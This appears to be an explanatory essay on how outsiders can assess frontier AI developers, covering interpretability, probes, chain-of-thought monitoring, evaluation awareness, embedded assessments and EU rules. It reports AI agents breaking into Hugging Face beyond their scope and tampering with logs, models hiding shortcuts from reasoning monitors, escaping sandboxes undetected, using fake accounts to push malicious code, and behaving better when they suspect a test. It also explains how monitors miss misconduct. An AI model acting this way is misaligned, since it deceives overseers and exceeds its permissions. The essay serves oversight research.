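Some researchers called the essay a historic advance. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be roughly right, because they probably measure different things. Someone who can name what each neuron responds to still has to work out how large numbers of neurons together produce an answer. OpenAI was more pessimistic a year earlier. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as a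 dense web that nobody can easily decipher, and reports on training special models with simpler steps.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activity. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites supporting evidence from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But outsiders don't know whether this holds for closed models with secret architectures. A description based on familiar texts may also fail in new situations, and people want interpretability largely because models may behave unexpectedly in them.

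Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against its critics. Some think large networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that people built these closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists do not seem discouraged. Others think engineers can manage without theory, which he compares to structural engineers working without models of wind. To those who say interpretability has not improved any models, he offers examples, including the discovery of mechanisms called induction heads, which helped researchers design better models of another type.

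Potts concedes a good deal on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool had detected the problem beforehand. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would invest in interpretability to prepare for when those tests began to fail.

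Interpretability research has produced false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Sparse autoencoders, probes and other popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Results for trained models can also be unstable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

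Engineers can catch such mistakes by acting on the explanation and checking the result. Goodfire tested its account of Olmo's faulty training pairs by correcting the pairs and retraining the model. An outsider who cannot retrain the model can't run this test, but can at least ask whether the same method would produce an equally convincing explanation of a random network.

### Monitors that use internal activity

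Activation monitors are easier to judge than maps of features, because a developer can count how often they are right on labelled examples. The best recent result is Goodfire's work on reward hacking, in which probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. Goodfire reports that the probes also worked well on material quite unlike their training examples. Probes are useful when an agent interferes with its own records, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in, because deleting text afterwards does not change the activations that a probe has already scored.

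The failures are just as well documented. Google's probe missed disguised attacks, and in the 2025 contest, auditors with probes wrongly accused honest models of sandbagging. A developer can tolerate both kinds of error if it backs up the probe with further checks. An outsider would need error rates for attackers who adapt and for faults that nobody has yet collected examples of, and no test on existing examples can supply those.

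### What a chain of thought can give away

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains evidence that no record of its actions could provide. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators found this in one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the agent then decided to continue. Its actions alone would have shown an attack, but not that the agent had recognised the attack was outside its intended scope.

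Even a weaker model can use such evidence to monitor a stronger one. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking, and found that reading its chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) calls the method promising but fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

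A model's written reasoning has since become less dependable. A model that can work through a problem internally need not leave a record of its steps. AISI therefore measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up for tens of thousands of words.

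AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report on how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Developers largely agree. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them as they get more intelligent, although it calls its measures of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect. Those measures show what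 a model could conceal, not whether it does. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs, but METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered their reasoning.

### How a penalty hid the evidence at Google

A developer can also spoil this evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

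The model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

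An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets one point for passing a set of tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6, while a shortcut always passes and scores 1. The developer then deducts half a point whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. Cheating openly now scores 0.5, which is less than honest work, but cheating silently still scores 1. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so it pushes the model towards cheating silently unless the model has to write out the shortcut to take it. The better a model is at unwritten reasoning, the less often it will have to do so.

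In Google's run, counting the model's mentions of cheating would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse. Even a perfect monitor that saw only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. Google discovered the problem because it could examine the solutions and compare two runs. An assessor who received only the reasoning could not have told whether the model had stopped cheating or had only stopped mentioning it.

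Such penalties do not always have this effect. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light pressure on the reasoning made agents more capable and better aligned, though heavier pressure taught them to hide their intentions. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls the earlier research inconsistent. Anthropic has had the same kind of accident as Google. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models may inherit hidden thinking if developers train them on an affected model's reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic relies little on the chain of thought in its published risk report, so the mistakes weaken that report's conclusions less than they might have.

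If customers or regulators punished developers for alarming sentences in a model's chain of thought, developers might also deliberately train the model to stop writing them. The best argument for keeping chains of thought private is based on this risk.

### When the model suspects a test

Potts planned to rely on behavioural tests until they stopped working, and they may already be failing. AISI reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote outright that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

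A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. But if suspicion changes its behavior, most of the test results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. After 1,000 sessions without misconduct, an assessor could normally be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those sessions, only 40 would resemble ordinary use, and the assessor could be 95% confident only that the rate in ordinary use was below about 7%.

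There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested, as in the o3 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model had Fable 5.2's two rates and recognised 96% of tests, it would cheat about 8% of the time in tests and 34% of the time with users.

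Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

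This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement between a developer, Anthropic, and a government tester, AISI. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Newer models behaved better when the test was repeated, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

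Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting misconduct as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the scene is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence once the model suspects a test, so these tests are now better at detecting misalignment than at ruling it out.

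Even the 96% may become harder to measure. OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about tests and oversight increased during training, and they warn that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought. A lower figure for the next model could therefore mean that it reasons less about being tested, or that less of this reasoning appears in its chain of thought.

### AI systems as investigators

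Developers now have far more records than people can read, so they use AI to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the largest such search the company has described in detail. Anthropic started with about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The search found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

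In an earlier search, in July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them and reported three break-ins. The agent had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic discovered them in August, only because it was assembling records to share with METR, an outside organization. Anthropic could correct its mistake, but until then any outsider who had accepted the July result had the wrong count.

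Outside investigators have the same difficulty. According to Axios, those who examined the Hugging Face break-in had so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". AISI built an AI monitor to count cheating in its own tests and adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms. It treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may still miss cases.

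Monitors that check only an agent's actions are also becoming less effective. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards. In the weakest simulated sandbox, the model escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of sessions, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all sessions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

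### Why a good monitor cannot certify a model

Even a monitor with excellent test results can tell an outsider very little when misconduct is rare. Suppose it catches 93% of bad sessions, about the rate that Reflection AI's probe achieved on harmful chunks of conversation, and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. One session in 10,000 is bad. In a million sessions, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
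|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Good sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,092 | 989,908 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged session is bad is

0.93 × 0.0001 / (0.93 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0092

or about one in 109. More than 99% of the alarms are false, because good sessions are so much more common that 1% of them far outnumber all the bad ones.

The flags still help the firm a great deal, because a flagged session is 92 times as likely to be bad as a random one. At five minutes each, reading the flagged sessions would take about 840 hours, compared with 83,000 for all of them. The firm could also send the flagged sessions to a slower monitor. If that monitor caught 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 84 bad sessions and 100 good ones would remain, which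 staff could read in two days.

An outsider who wants to know whether the model is safe has a harder problem, because they can learn almost nothing about how often it misbehaves from the number of alarms. A model that never misbehaved would cause about 10,000 alarms in a million sessions, 92 fewer than this one, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 100. More sessions would reduce the effect of chance, but if the false-alarm rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, that difference would still add more alarms than all the bad sessions do.

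Reading the flagged sessions would reveal much more, if the developer allowed it. If reviewers read them all and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three sessions in a million were bad. That conclusion depends on the monitor catching 93% of this model's misconduct, a rate the developer measured on misconduct it already knew how to recognise. A new model might hide its misconduct well enough for the monitor to catch only 20% of it. If 100 sessions in a million were bad for both models, reviewers would find 20 of them instead of 93, and the new model would appear to be an improvement.

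## What outside assessors have been allowed to see and to publish

An outsider can read a developer's flagged sessions or training records only if the developer agrees, and until recently assessors often saw just the finished model. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer and have access to some of its internal models, data and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names four organisations that will do this at the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The programme is a good case for examining the difference between developer control and outside oversight, because OpenAI uses one name for both.

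### Four assessors, two kinds of work

Goodfire's part is the closest to ordinary engineering. Its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

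Goodfire's business ties also make it an odd choice for an independent assessor. OpenAI had considered buying it, and Mowshowitz recounts a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of its investors. Only three of the four assessors OpenAI has admitted should count as outside oversight, though these ties don't make Goodfire's science worse, and its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

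Those three plan to report to the public. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. It plans one report on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine the monitors.

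Transluce, a non-profit, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought, which OpenAI hides from customers, and many records of earlier training and test runs.

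The table applies the four questions about control and oversight to each assessor, then adds the practical terms.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine? | Apollo proposed four claims to test, but OpenAI controls access | METR, within one agreed training run | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides | Unclear, but the work serves OpenAI's researchers |
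| Who sees the evidence? | Apollo's team, then the public after redaction | METR's team, then the public after redaction | Transluce's team and a board committee, then the public after redaction | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Who may publish? | Apollo, in two reports | METR, after redaction | Transluce, but only about released models | Goodfire, as the work progresses |
| Who can make OpenAI act? | OpenAI's management and board | OpenAI's management and board | OpenAI's management and board | OpenAI's management and board |
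| Duration | Four months | In phases | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Payment | Unclear | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |
| Access to staff | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before serious talks with others | Unclear | A contact at OpenAI; no interviews in the published terms | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
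| Appeal | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then the board committee | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

The fourth row is the same for all four assessors, who can look for faults and publish findings, within limits, but cannot make OpenAI correct anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the programme began that such work "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions.

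### How the terms shape a finding

Of the three, Transluce has published the most useful terms. It can request more access during the six weeks, and although OpenAI may refuse, Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to requests. If it refused to share the records of a test, for example, readers would know and could put less trust in the conclusions about that test.

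Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators. Assessors' terms vary so much that "We had access to internal models" could describe a week with one model or four months with ten. Readers can compare two assessments only if both describe their conditions in the same way. AEF-1 lets readers see when access was weak, but it does not make developers offer more.

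OpenAI also sees Transluce's report before publication and may request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so read literally, this term could let OpenAI ask for nearly all the evidence to be removed. Transluce can dispute a request, first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and finally with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings and has some authority over the company, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

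A stricter rule covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may study at least one, but it can publish results only about released models. This is probably the most damaging restriction on Transluce, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so long before anyone would have released them. If Transluce found that a test missed deception in an internal model, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

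Apollo is better protected against redaction in one respect. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The public might therefore read that training had rewarded a model for evading its monitors, but have to trust Apollo on this because every example had been removed.

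Apollo's rule on conversations with employees is more complicated. An engineer might, for example, tell Apollo that a monitor stopped working for a week and nobody noticed.

1. Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If it finds proof, it can publish the finding.
2. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement that the engineer's account is true.
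3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish the account, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule, since employees misremember things and an assessor who published every rumour would deserve little trust. But the rule works worst for problems that left no record, which are the ones an assessor most needs employees to mention. It also lets the company decide whether an unfavourable account is published.

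These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had useful access, including to the model's raw chain of thought. But it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post, so OpenAI could have blocked publication. Under the November terms, as Apollo and Transluce describe them, OpenAI can ask for cuts, and the assessor can tell readers that the cuts mattered.

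Money is less of a problem than access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. METR accepts none for its risk assessments either, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In its list of these exercises, METR marks 12 on models from OpenAI and Anthropic as partnerships. The three it carried out with no company involvement were all on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, METR needs the developer's cooperation each time.

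### The argument over "employee-like access"

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field, and Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. The terms OpenAI announced two months later fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

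NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported critics' objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems that no official document mentions. Interviews also help because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

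Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits this kind of help. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer who isn't on the list therefore cannot discuss the substance of a problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a process for obtaining OpenAI's statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

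OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small. Outsiders who could read every internal message would see personal matters and trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. The company has also agreed with Transluce on a broader assessment in early 2027, and Mowshowitz gives it credit for admitting credible assessors when nobody forced it to. But Altman promised employee-like access without mentioning a trial period, and the reasons for starting small already applied in September. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling an accord with the White House, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

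Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public over what the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

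OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", in the plural, as well as training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. METR's assignment, by contrast, named a single training run from the start. Still, "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over which ones to share, and Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests more could follow.

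If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could not do the job it announced. One part of one model's training is relevant mainly to the first of the four claims, that training did not reward subversion, and it is only a fraction of the training that claim covers. Suppose OpenAI trained a model in ten parts and one of them rewarded subversion. An assessor who saw one part chosen at random would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and if OpenAI chose the part, nobody outside the company could calculate the odds of missing it.

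Nightingale reached much the same conclusion in a memo, writing that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo adds little independent weight. Apollo's own verdict counts for more. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's.

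The public knows about this disagreement because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, OpenAI could have narrowed the assessment and Apollo would have had to either stay silent or leave. Apollo's disclosure also revealed a weakness in the programme, since an assessor that must bargain with the company over what it may see is a poor substitute for an inspector. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity and that outside organisations such as Apollo can help the industry keep itself safe.

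### The fired researchers

The dispute over access began before OpenAI had chosen its assessors. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper describing chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but fragile. Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

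The three denied the accusation in an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They warned that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had previously been normal at OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the researchers alleged OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared the company would retreat from its promise on embedded evaluators.

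OpenAI denied this. It said the three had mishandled sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also said it had not abandoned its commitment. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company replied to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

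These statements do not settle who is right. A company that lets outsiders in has to be able to discipline employees who give away secrets without permission, and it cannot easily publish the details of a leak to prove it happened. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Their prediction about embedded evaluators held up better than OpenAI's assurance, since the November terms were much narrower than Altman's promise, which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" after the announcement. However, the accuracy of that prediction does not show why the three lost their jobs.

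The firings can weaken the assessments even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An engineer considering talking to Apollo knows that OpenAI recently dismissed three colleagues over alleged disclosures to an outside safety organisation. The engineer may not know exactly which disclosures broke the rules, so the safest course is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating clearly what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish them for it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for assessors to be protected from retaliation, but employees who talk to them need that protection at least as much.

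### Anthropic's pledge

In September, Amodei and other leaders of AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Altman's promise came later, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response to Anthropic's.

The best evidence of outside access at Anthropic since the pledge is two reviews that METR published in October and November, both of which drew on material the company had withheld from the public. But METR had already spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system in March, six months before the pledge, so the reviews do not show that the pledge changed much. Access to particular evidence for one review is also narrower than an employee's access, because an employee can follow up a question by looking in another team's files or asking a colleague.

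The two companies are therefore hard to rank. OpenAI has admitted assessors on public terms and has received plenty of criticism as a result. Anthropic has let METR publish some uncomfortable conclusions. A company could avoid criticism of its terms by announcing none, which is a good reason to judge both companies by what their assessors eventually report.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, was that Anthropic was right.

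METR disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company had supported the claim. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

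The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. A model that is safe because its developer has aligned it well might stay safe as it improves, but one that is safe because it cannot yet do enough harm becomes more dangerous with each improvement unless the safeguards improve too. A customer or regulator who saw only the word "low" could not have told which reason applied to Anthropic.

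METR published its second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on November 5. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. According to NPR, the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models autonomously, and prompted calls for regulation.

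Here too METR disagreed with the company, saying that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but that it based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR agreed that the threshold applied, but it had estimated a doubling from data about Anthropic's existing models.

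Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully judge METR's estimate and have to trust its reading of what was removed. Anthropic said this evidence could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, because details of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same, and if the speed-up is dangerous, spreading it would increase the danger.

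In November, OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text, a release Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Readers can repeat that calculation because the data are public, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the one behind the doubling at Anthropic.

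### What the companies would probably have kept to themselves

Outside access is worthwhile mainly if it reveals things that a developer would not have disclosed. By that standard, METR's conclusion about Anthropic's monitoring is the most valuable. Anthropic left the examples out of the public version, which gave readers a better impression of its monitoring than METR, which had seen both versions, thought it deserved. The company may have had sound reasons to withhold each example, but it had little reason to tell readers that the omissions made its monitoring look stronger.

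The explanation for the low risk probably belongs in the same group. A developer is happy to publish that its models pose little danger, but much less willing to add that this is mostly because they aren't capable enough yet. METR also found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI would have been unlikely to publicize those gaps while facing criticism over what the agents had done.

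The case for the acceleration is weaker. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors, so the company had a motive to report some speed-up itself. But a large speed-up invites regulation and raises the question of whether the company has reached its own safety threshold. Its August report had already covered the subject and, in METR's view, understated the speed-up. So Anthropic would probably have disclosed that research was accelerating, but with a lower estimate or a later date.

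Outside access can also help a company learn about itself. Anthropic, for example, came across a fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. This benefit depends on someone asking for records the company would not otherwise have gathered, so it would shrink if a developer could limit every request to material it had already checked.

Companies agreed to all of these reviews, so the results are a biased sample. A developer with something worse to hide could refuse an assessor, or admit one only to work where it expected no trouble. Readers cannot tell from published findings how often this happens. A record of refused requests would give the first indication, and Transluce has committed to keeping one during its six weeks at OpenAI, which end in mid-January 2027.

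## What transparency rules require of frontier developers and what they could require

Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refuses because OpenAI agreed to that term, and OpenAI could leave it out of the next agreement. A law can make disclosure compulsory, as the European Union and California already do for frontier developers. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on developers' promises.

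### The European Union

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The public gets only the summary. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can ask for the full documentation, and businesses that build on the model receive a shorter version.

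The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to test the model by methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model against theft and attack.

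A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, defines these phrases more precisely. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others have to prove compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, but has to publish summaries of them only if this helps to assess or reduce a risk.

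According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models and to give those evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip this if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is generous because qualified evaluators are scarce.

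Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. Under *Article 91* it can demand documents, and under *Article 92* it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the weights, for permission to inspect and modify the system while it runs, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the inspectors looked at. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

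This is the employee-like access that Altman promised and that OpenAI's assessors did not get. On paper, the Commission takes three of the four questions about oversight out of the developer's hands, because it chooses what to examine, sees the evidence and can make the developer act. The exception is publication, because the experts have to keep what they learn confidential.

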